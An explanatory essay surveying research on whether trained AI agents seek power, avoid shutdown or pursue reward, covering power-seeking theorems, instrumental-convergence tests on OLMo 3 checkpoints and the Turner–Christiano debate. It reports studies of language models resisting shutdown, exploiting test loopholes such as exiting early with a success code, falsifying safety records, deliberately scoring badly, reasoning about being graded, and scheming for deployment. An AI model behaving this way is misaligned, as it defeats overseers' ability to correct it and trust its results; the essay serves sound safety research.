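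Suppose the agent can go to a red room or a blue room from either of two starting points, and the developers reward red. After a short training run, it goes to red from one starting point and to blue from the other. Under any goal compatible with both choices, red must be at least as valuable as blue and blue at least as valuable as red, so the two must be equally valuable. The single mistake therefore removes the developers' goal from the set of compatible goals. If every level of a game has its own states, the set instead keeps contrived goals, such as reaching the coin in the 95 levels the agent solves and missing it in the 5 it fails.

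The $n/(n+1)$ majority still holds, because the swap changes only rewards outside training. But it would also hold if the agent had behaved arbitrarily in training, so the theorem applies equally to well-trained and untrained agents. Mistakes in training weaken the separate premise that the agent has a goal and will pursue it competently in new situations. If only contrived goals fit the agent's behavior in training, we have little reason to expect it to pursue one of them optimally later.

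One can repair the definition by including every goal for which the agent's training behaviour was within some margin of optimal. A wide enough margin includes the developers' goal again, and the swap still works. The agent needn't be optimal in the new state either. If it is more likely to take the better of its two actions, the same goals favour avoiding shutdown.

A harder problem is that rewards outside training can affect which action was best in training. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step by staying in a training state, but an action it never takes leads from there to the start of the three-room example. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 10. Suppose also that one of the four final states has a reward of 5. If that state is a room, leaving is worth 40.5, so staying wasn't optimal and the goal isn't compatible. Leaving is worth only 4.5 if the reward is on shutdown, so that is the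 only compatible goal of the four.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to its training states. For the swap to work under their definition, rewards in the new situation must also not change which training action was best. The easiest way to ensure this is to assume that no training state leads to the new situation. The assumption that the agent can't return is stronger than necessary, because only the shutdown state and the rooms used in the swaps have to be new. If the agent can return to familiar states with positive rewards, shutdown becomes less attractive.

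### Are swapped goals equally likely?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the random draw of goals is implausible because it implies that training provides no evidence about an agent's preferences in states it hasn't visited. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Modern networks learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent could similarly learn that it should honour shutdown requests.

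Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and others, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Most of the behaviour depended on the instruction, so these models are clearly not drawing a new preference at random in each situation. But the Grok 4 result is a reason not to assume that every model learns the right rule.

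The CoinRun result supports both sides. If the agent had drawn rewards for unfamiliar states at random, we would not expect it to run to the end of every level. It generalised from a feature, as Thorstad would expect, but it picked up the wrong one, the end of the level instead of the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the assumptions they would like others to relax, but a moderate bias doesn't overturn their result. If each goal that favours shutdown is $k$ times as likely as each of its $n$ swapped versions, the chance of drawing a goal that favours shutdown is $k/(k+n)$. For $k = 10$, this is 77 per cent with three rooms and 1 per cent with a thousand.

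Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the number of alternatives should not matter this much. Someone who would help an old lady across the street doesn't become likely to harm her just because there are many ways to harm her. If training teaches an agent to avoid a whole class of actions, adding more actions to that class barely changes its behaviour. In the formula, $k$ would have to grow with $n$.

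The same paper shows that the count also depends on how one divides up the states. Suppose the single shutdown state becomes "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With five dream states and three rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland for five-eighths of goals. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should choose to enter it. Either they would, and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or they wouldn't, because all the dream states are much alike, and counting states is not a good guide to what agents will choose.

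### From avoiding shutdown to gathering resources

People usually worry that powerful AI will take resources or control from humans, which is a much stronger claim than that it will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that power in their sense is just the ability to achieve goals, which an agent could want in order to help people. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

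Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence that doesn't count states. Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had shut down. Dreamland doesn't change the comparison if the surviving agent could also bring about the outcomes available there.

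The case for resources is weaker because money or computing power would have to help with every possible goal, which Tarsney says takes quite a bit of idealisation. Most real choices also open some possibilities and close others, so neither option counts as more powerful. Tarsney expects the prediction to be more useful for agents with a chance of near-absolute power.

Tarsney's agents also maximise expected utility, so this defence reintroduces the assumption of optimality. Tarsney treats expected utility maximisation as a substantial assumption and doubts the common argument that training must eventually produce agents that satisfy it.

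### The assumption that carries the result

Turner has become more cautious about the step from optimal to trained policies. The 2019 paper already warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, but said its main conclusions should still generalise. The 2022 paper with Tadepalli adds that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a network that tries to maximise it, a point Turner had argued in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment, and considers retargetability more likely to apply to real training.

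Retargetability removes the need for optimality, but a prediction about a trained agent then depends mainly on whether training could as easily have produced the swapped goals. The theorems assume this symmetry or leave it open, and none derives it from how networks learn. Longer training doesn't clearly make the symmetry more plausible. It may make an agent better at reaching distant outcomes, which the theorems also require, but training with many shutdown requests that the agent must honour could make goals that favour shutdown far more likely than their swapped versions.

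## Behaviour measured at successive checkpoints

If a prediction about optimal agents describes where training leads, the predicted behaviour should become more common as training goes on. Researchers can check this by running the same test on many checkpoints of one training run, if the developer publishes them. The OLMo 3 family of open language models includes public checkpoints from every stage of training.

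*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these checkpoints to look for instrumental convergence, a hypothesised tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue similar intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown.

### Sixteen checkpoints of OLMo 3

OLMo-3-7B-Think is a model with 7 billion parameters that reasons before it answers. After pretraining, its developers fine-tuned it on example answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on choices between pairs of answers, and finally RLVR. Alparslan and colleagues tested the model after fine-tuning, after DPO, at 13 points during RLVR, and at the end.

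Every checkpoint answered the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The prompts cover shutdown avoidance, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as flagged. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers.

| Checkpoint | Answers flagged by GPT-4o | Rate | 95% interval | Answers on which the judges agree |
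|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 16–36% | 57 |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% | 49 |
| RLVR step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–50% | 50 |
| Step 75 | 31 | 40.8% | 29–51% | 44 |
| Step 100 | 28 | 36.8% | 26–49% | 48 |
| Step 125 | 27 | 35.5% | 25–46% | 49 |
| Step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 24–45% | 50 |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 42 |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% | 47 |
| Step 350 | 28 | 36.8% | 26–47% | 48 |
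| Step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 25–46% | 49 |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22–43% | 53 |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 59 |
| Step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% | 11–28% | 61 |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9–25% | 63 |
| Final | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% | 67 |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate of the behaviour rises through DPO and early RLVR, peaks near step 200, and then falls below its starting level. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, but they tested only the first and last of these checkpoints, so they could not tell whether it also peaked in between.

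The evidence for a rise during RLVR is weak. The ten checkpoints from the end of DPO to step 450 average 38.0 per cent, almost exactly the rate right after DPO. Only step 200 stands out, by about six answers, and the rate is back at 38.2 per cent by step 275. The table fits a simpler description just as well, in which the rate rises during DPO, stays level for about 450 steps of RLVR, and then falls.

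Many individual answers changed even where the number of flagged answers barely did. Step 800 has 17 flagged answers and the fine-tuned model has 19, but their labels differ on 22 of the 76 prompts, with 10 flagged only at step 800 and 12 only for the fine-tuned model.

The evidence for the fall at the end is stronger. Compared with the fine-tuned model, the final one lost 13 flags and gained 3. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the split is 17 to 7, and one at least that uneven would happen about 6 per cent of the time.

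Alparslan and colleagues' own tests give similar results for the smaller model, but their paper reports them inconsistently. The p-values (the chance of a difference this large if nothing had changed) are 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract, but 0.009 and 0.02 in the text. Both tests are only for a fall, and testing for a change in either direction would roughly double the p-values. The cut-off at 0.5 also makes the fall look larger, because the flagged share dropped by more than half while the average score dropped by about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224.

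### A curve from one judge

The two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of answers at step 200 and on 88 per cent at the end. Gemini may have flagged almost nothing, so that the judges agreed whenever GPT-4o didn't flag an answer either. That would explain why the number of flagged answers and the number of agreements add up to exactly 76 in ten of the table's 16 rows, and come within three of it in the other six. Alparslan and colleagues suggest instead that the final answers are easier to classify.

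The scores also fit this. At the fine-tuned and final checkpoints, the average difference between the two judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had given zero every time. Either Gemini detected almost no instrumental convergence at any checkpoint, or something went wrong in collecting its scores. Either way, the rise and fall come from GPT-4o's scores alone, and Gemini's scores don't confirm them. Alparslan and colleagues recommend checking a sample of answers with human judges.

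The limit on answer length could also have produced some of the fall. Each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write many thousands. If the later checkpoints reasoned for longer, more of their answers would have been cut off before reaching a plan, leaving less for GPT-4o to flag. But the fine-tuned model may already have reached the limit just as often. Alparslan and colleagues don't report how many answers reached it at each checkpoint, although they kept the answers and could count them.

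They checked whether the wording of the prompts explains the trend. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone, then removed from the scores the pattern that best predicted this label. The average score stayed the same to three decimal places at all 16 checkpoints. Such an exact match probably means the method leaves averages unchanged whatever the data, in which case it couldn't have found a problem. A better argument against this explanation is that every checkpoint answered the same prompts, so their wording could explain the trend only if the model or the judge came to react to it differently.

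### Whether the reward favoured the behaviour

Even a perfectly measured fall wouldn't refute the power-seeking theorems, because they apply only to agents that can reach more outcomes by staying on. Nothing the model could do about shutdown, copies of itself or human oversight would improve its score on the maths and programming problems used in RLVR. The best policy for these problems could therefore give any answer to a question about shutdown. Alparslan and colleagues similarly say that correct answers give little direct incentive to gather resources or deceive anyone.

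The model's answers to the 76 prompts still changed, because the same weights produce all its answers. Other tests of OLMo 3 suggest what may have changed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints on harmful requests, using a different judge. DPO again raised the share of unsafe answers, and RLVR then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, one of the two sets of requests. Between fine-tuning and the end of training, the reasoning model's share fell from 8.9 to 7.6 per cent on SORRY-Bench and rose from 13.8 to 15.3 per cent on the other set, AILuminate.

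DPO may therefore have made the model more likely to comply with whatever a prompt requests, including a devious plan. That would explain the rise on both kinds of test even if the model's goals did not change.

Latif and colleagues also tested models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, each on different tasks. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests.

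| Tasks used in reinforcement learning | Unsafe answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 10.3% |
| A mixture | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Maths | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

These models differ in both their data and their rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. But a single general tendency of reinforcement learning seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

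Training can also weaken useful abilities as a side effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed the code-trained version over 2,400 steps and found that its recall of obligations stated earlier in the prompt fell from 0.59 to 0.51. A simple classifier using the network's internal activations could identify the right obligation about as well as before, so the model may have kept the information but used it less. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined quirks that another open model family, Tülu 3, had picked up in fine-tuning. Some grew during DPO and RLVR and others shrank, and the paper found no simple way to predict which would grow.

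Results are different when a behaviour earns reward. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using OLMo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models.

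The programming tasks had three deliberate loopholes. For example, a model could end the program with a success code before any test had run. Such an answer earns the same reward as a correct one and is often much easier to write, so a policy that cheats can be optimal under this reward.

Without a description of the loopholes, the original models never used them, so training had no cheating to reinforce. Golechha and colleagues therefore described the loopholes in the prompt but asked the models not to use them, and in most runs the models learned to cheat anyway. In another setting, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned the loopholes. Both OLMo models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

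The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model misbehaved in 65 per cent of attempts at the Frame Colleague test, but in only 2.5 to 5.5 per cent of attempts at the three other tests. A control model trained the same way but with the loopholes closed also drifted slightly toward misbehaviour. The clearest result is that training strengthened the rewarded behaviour once the model had found it.

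### Reasoning about being tested

Some behaviours have become more common during reinforcement learning even though no reward targeted them directly. In September 2025, Schoen and others at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the reasoning model o3 increasingly reasoned that it might be in an alignment test during a part of its reinforcement learning that trained only for capabilities, before any safety training. The share of answers with such reasoning on a set of alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

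In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI studied a broader category it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. Metagaming rose on capability tests as well as alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length barely changed. OpenAI suggests that thinking about how an answer will be graded helps a model earn reward on many tasks. If so, training favoured this reasoning indirectly.

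More reasoning about oversight (metagaming) didn't always change the model's actions. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a survey about power-seeking, metagaming rose during training, while the rate of misaligned actions went up and down with no significant overall change.

The later stages of o3's training changed both, in opposite directions on two tests. The first test gives the model a reason to falsify safety records. In the second, the model might deliberately score badly to avoid losing its abilities.

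| Test | Measure | Late in reinforcement learning | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Falsifying records | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the drop in metagaming in the first test means the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

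OLMo 3 shows a much smaller rise. At each stage, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, sampled 3,000 answers to prompts from an honesty test, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the model had mentioned being tested.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
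| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the smaller model, the whole increase happened during fine-tuning. In the larger one, the rate rose during fine-tuning and then by about the same amount afterwards, mostly in the last stage. Heidari and colleagues also found a direction in the network's activations that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations. It was already present in the pretrained model, changed during fine-tuning and then stayed almost the same, even though what the larger model wrote about being tested kept changing.

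These figures aren't directly comparable with those for o3, because the prompts and judges differ. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness and found that they barely correlate, so a rise on one is weak evidence of a rise on another.

### Role-play and missing controls

Many researchers doubt that tests of this kind measure what their names suggest. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare them with 1960s and 1970s experiments that tried to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and often prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in studies of AI deception, including missing control conditions and unclear theories of what would count as evidence. They also object to using words such as "pretending" and "willing" to describe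 systems that can play almost any role.

In one example, a model receives conflicting instructions to finish a task and to shut down. If it sometimes finishes the task, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. No one would be alarmed if a model given equally contradictory instructions about dessert sometimes recommended one and sometimes another.

The OLMo 3 study avoids some of these problems. It reports results for all 76 prompts, and each checkpoint serves as a comparison for the others. But some of its prompts invite the behaviour they test for. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and the user asks for its plan, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that lists covert steps is doing what the user asked. GPT-4o's instructions define instrumental convergence as pursuing aims nobody explicitly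 requested, so it isn't clear that such an answer should count.

Matched harmless prompts, such as a request for a plan to keep a birthday party secret, would help interpret the curve. If covert planning rose and fell on these prompts too, the curve would reflect how readily the model follows such requests. The original prompts also ask only for text, and a model that describes how it would avoid shutdown may not try to avoid it when it has the means.

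Judges can also mistake confusion for bad intent. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judges in their tests had marked gibberish, evasive replies and philosophical discussion as misaligned, so they rewrote the judges' instructions. These errors matter especially across a series of checkpoints, because a run that temporarily produces garbled text could appear to become misaligned and then recover.

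The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (LessWrong, 2026) criticises the concept of metagaming. It argues that a language model only ever receives text and that any capable model will consider where the text came from, so there is no clear line between the scenario and what lies outside it. One of the researchers behind the idea replied that the concept is loose and needs a better definition, but pointed to cases where o3 reasoned about monitors or scoring that its task had never mentioned.

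Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measure reward-seeking without relying on what the model writes about its motives. They trained one copy of each o3 checkpoint on invented documents saying that graders reward a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy used the style in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the checkpoint would have a gap of 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

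This gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. It stayed small when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so a general change in obedience is an unlikely explanation. A coding style is much easier to identify than an intention.

### Stopping at a different step

A training run stopped early can produce a model that shows more of a behaviour than the finished model does. By GPT-4o's count, the OLMo 3 model gave 27 flagged answers at step 450, three times as many as at the end of the run.

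In other runs, unwanted behaviour appears only near the end of training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. In earlier work, this kind of fine-tuning had led GPT-4o to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, developed this wider misalignment in both of their runs.

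For each affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint at which misalignment was not statistically significantly different from that of a model fine-tuned on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point at step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93 per cent of the task in one run and 100 per cent in the other. The average across all seven affected runs was 93 per cent, although one run had learned only 75 per cent. A non-significant difference doesn't rule out a small amount of misalignment, but stopping early clearly avoided most of it, usually with little loss of task performance.

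A behaviour can also disappear and come back. In one of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to cheat. Its reward then collapsed to nearly zero, and a test during the collapse would have found almost no cheating. With more training, the model learned to cheat again, more reliably than before.

A correct prediction about the end of training can therefore overstate or understate the behaviour of a model whose training stopped earlier. Developers need to test the checkpoint they plan to release, and testing the checkpoints before and after it would show whether the behaviour was still changing.

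## The dispute over whether trained agents will seek reward

The growing gap in the grader's favour during o3's training bears on an older dispute. In July 2022 Alex Turner, who had worked on the power-seeking theorems, argued in the LessWrong essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents whose main goal is reward. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, disagreed in the comments. Both accepted that training doesn't find the optimal policy, but they disagreed about whether the optimum is still a good guide to what training produces.

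### Turner's case

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. An agent can score very well without being one. Suppose developers press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot picks up a can, its network is processing the can and the bin, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move the arm. If nothing in the network was working out how to get the button pressed, training has no such computation to strengthen. (Turner later narrowed this to the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.)

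Turner expects the robot to leave the button alone even if it eventually learns how the button works, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and the robot would then put less rubbish in the bin.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge to a reward-maximising policy, but the proofs require the agent to keep trying every action. A real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. Turner uses cocaine as an analogy. It is extremely rewarding, but people can avoid addiction by never trying it.

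Another common argument is that training selects agents for high reward, so it must produce agents that pursue reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their goal. Selection for reward also favours everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a particular object, and that object is the only red one around, training favours seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

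### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, and that trained policies probably aren't purely optimising anything. But he argued that if model A gets a lower loss than model B, that is strong evidence that training will produce A. An agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the reward-focused policy. Anyone who expects this prediction to fail has to explain what specifically prevents it, because the fact that training is imperfect applies to every prediction.

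He also thought Turner's argument would rule out too much, since GPT-3 presumably began with no computations about the meanings of words, yet training produced some. He did not think exploration was the obstacle either. Unless developers take extraordinary care over the reward, the behaviour that earns the most reward already differs from the intended behaviour in ordinary attempts at the task, so training can favour reward without the agent discovering anything unusual. As for evolution, people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy descendants, and he expected further selection to strengthen it.

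Turner replied that an outcome's lower loss is a reason to expect it but doesn't explain how training would reach it. In pretraining, every example includes the actual next word, so the gradient points toward that word whatever the model would have predicted. In reinforcement learning, the gradient depends on the actions the agent took. GPT-3 is therefore a weak analogy for an agent that never tries the better action, but a much better one for an agent that sometimes does, which is the case Christiano had in mind.

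### Raspberries and a blueberry

Turner illustrated the exploration problem with an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry it reached and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. The agent learns only from what it tries, so training can't make it seek the blueberry if it never enters the maze.

The strength of Turner's argument depends on the length of the training run. In a run of 2,000 steps with 768 episodes each, or about 1.5 million episodes, an agent that gets through the maze once in a million episodes has a 78 per cent chance of finding the blueberry at least once. Training can then use the large reward to reinforce that behaviour. If the agent gets through only once in a billion episodes, the chance is 0.15 per cent. The argument therefore works for behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces, but not for behaviour that is merely uncommon.

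Turner added that a more sophisticated agent might avoid the maze on purpose. It could predict that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries.

Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the reward of 100, so any sensible planner would go and get the blueberry. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do so, though nobody reported running the test. Someone else objected that such planners also rely on learned estimates of how good each situation is, and these might still be higher for raspberries. The commenter replied that EfficientZero corrects those estimates whenever its planning finds something better, and wouldn't work otherwise.

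The commenter's objection is convincing for agents that choose actions by predicting reward, as long as their experience lets them predict it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy without planning ahead. GRPO, the usual method for training reasoning models, is another. But a reasoning model can work out in words what a grader will probably reward, so it may plan even though the algorithm that trained it doesn't.

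### How hard selection pushes, and for how long

One commenter defended a weaker version of the selection argument, in which developers who select agents hard enough for doing well at something should expect agents that care about something like it. Turner asked what "hard enough" means. He noted that wolves with sniper rifles would be extremely fit, but no series of mutations leads to them, so selection could not produce them.

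Turner described a hypothetical glitch that would give AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, a million points after exactly the right 300 actions. Even if AlphaStar chose each right action with probability one half, it would succeed about once in $2\times10^{90}$ attempts. Turner complained that people predict reward-seeking without considering how strong the selection is, how large the network is or how long training lasts.

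Developers also select models by deciding when to stop training. The commenter suggested that stopping when a second measure is high selects for that measure as well as the one used in training. Turner replied that the second measure produces no gradients, and that choosing the best of 12 runs supplies less than 4 bits of selection ($\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$).

The commenter thought Turner's objection would be much stronger if it were based on training being finite. The objection would then be that agents trained to convergence might well care about reward, but nobody would train them that long. Turner accepted this as part of the argument, but doubted that "until convergence" means much for an agent acting in the real world, because it could never try everything.

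The two sides were closer than the essay's title suggests. Turner thought there was a 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents would base their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would value reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

### Counting the steps

A simple calculation shows when each side would be right. Suppose a model can respond to a task by seeking reward or by doing what the developers intended, and seeking reward earns $\Delta$ more on average. Let $O$ be the odds of reward-seeking, meaning its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Under the natural gradient rule from reward-model training, each step multiplies the odds by $e^{\eta\Delta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. After $T$ steps,

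$$\log O_T = \log O_0 + \eta\,\Delta\,T$$

The two responses become equally likely after $T = \log(1/O_0)/(\eta\Delta)$ steps. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000 and a step size of 1, that is about 691 steps for an advantage of 0.01 and about 6,908 for an advantage of 0.001.

Flawed tests can produce such advantages. Suppose each step trains the model on one random task, and seeking reward gains one point if the task's test is flawed and nothing otherwise. The average advantage is then 0.01 if one test in 100 is flawed, and 0.001 if one in 1,000 is.

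| Starting odds | Advantage | Steps to equal odds | Reward-seeking after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.01 | 691 | 99.9998% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.0035 | 1,974 | 52% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 6,908 | 0.7% |
| 1 to 1 million | 0.01 | 1,382 | 99.8% |
| 1 to 1 million | 0.001 | 13,816 | 0.0007% |
| 1 to 1 billion | 0.01 | 2,072 | 33% |

The optimal policy in every row is to seek reward, since doing so always earns more. But if the odds of seeking reward start at 1 to 1,000 and training lasts 2,000 steps, the advantage must be above about 0.0035 to predict that the model will mostly seek reward. With an advantage of 0.001, the prediction is that it mostly will not.

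Dividing the advantage by ten multiplies the number of steps by ten, while making reward-seeking a thousand times rarer at the start, at odds of 1 to 1 million, only doubles it. If these numbers are at all realistic, how often the grader is wrong matters more than exactly how rare reward-seeking is at the start. The last row is an exception, because a real run would probably never sample a response that occurs once in a billion, so its odds wouldn't grow.

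With ordinary gradient steps, which raise rare behaviours much more slowly, the 691 steps in the first row become about 51,000.

The advantage can also shrink. Suppose seeking reward helps at first only because the model isn't yet good at the tasks, and the advantage starts at 0.01 and halves every 300 steps. The advantage then adds up to only 4.3 over an unlimited run, less than the 6.9 needed for equal odds, so reward-seeking levels off at about 7 per cent however long training continues. If the advantage halves every 600 steps instead, the odds are equal after about 1,385 steps.

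### One behaviour or many

The count depends on treating reward-seeking as a single behaviour with a single probability. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so what it learns on one task can carry over to others, but nobody can predict how much.

In the example with one flawed test in 100, the network might learn a separate response for tasks with flawed tests. After about 691 steps, it would exploit half of the flawed tests and treat all other tasks as before. It might instead learn a general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards, and after the same number of steps that tendency would be equally likely to appear on every task. Reward would be the same throughout training in both cases, so training scores couldn't show which of the two the network had learned.

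Carry-over between tasks can also change how many steps reward-seeking needs to reach equal odds. Suppose each step uses one of 50 kinds of task, and reward-seeking has an advantage of 0.05 on every kind. If nothing carries over, each kind is trained on only one step in 50, and reward-seeking reaches equal odds after about 6,900 steps. If everything carries over, it does so after about 138. After a run of 2,000 steps, the agent would almost never seek reward in the first case and would almost always seek it in the second.

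*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of this competition. A model's expected reward is

$$p\,s_{\text{reward}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of reward-seeking, $s_{\text{reward}}$ is the average reward when the model seeks reward, and $s_{\text{local}}$ is the average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. All three can improve during training and carry over between tasks at different rates. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over well, while task-specific skills hardly do, it wins once the training tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

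The toy model always trains to convergence, so it can't be used to predict what a short run will produce. It also treats every response as either reward-seeking or not. One reader pointed out that general skills such as arithmetic probably carry over well too, which would reduce the advantage of seeking reward in the model.

### What Turner changed

Turner, who also writes as TurnTrout, has since withdrawn one of the original arguments. Turner had argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if training strengthened thoughts about reward early on, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have such thoughts for training to strengthen. The starting odds in the odds formula therefore aren't negligible. Turner also worries that models have learned the stereotype that smart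 AIs always seek reward, and may act it out.

Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimization more likely, but still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. Turner attributes almost all the reward hacking seen so far to specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy a test. Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

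The rate of eight in 33,000 shows that rewriting the function was rare at the end of that particular training, but it is weak evidence about longer training. The rate corresponds to odds of about 1 to 4,100. If rewriting the function had earned 0.01 more than the alternative, the odds formula would give equal odds after about 830 further steps.

### Motives that training favours equally

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to bring the two sides together in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that a pattern of thinking gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Several kinds of motive can do equally well by this standard:

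- A reward-seeker pursues reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and gets high reward so that developers will deploy it.
- A patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests in code and pleasing users in conversation, can add up to the same behaviour.

Training can't select between motives that produce identical behaviour, so the outcome also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, such as habits from pretraining and a bias toward simple or fast computations. They compare this to Bayesian inference, which combines prior odds with evidence. The odds formula has the same structure, with $\log O_0$ as the prior and $\eta\Delta T$ as the evidence.

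They don't expect training to reach optimal behaviour, so motives that earn somewhat less reward, including the ones developers intend, could keep a lot of influence. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have earned more reward. Longer training should weaken the influence of pretraining, but not necessarily of every prior.

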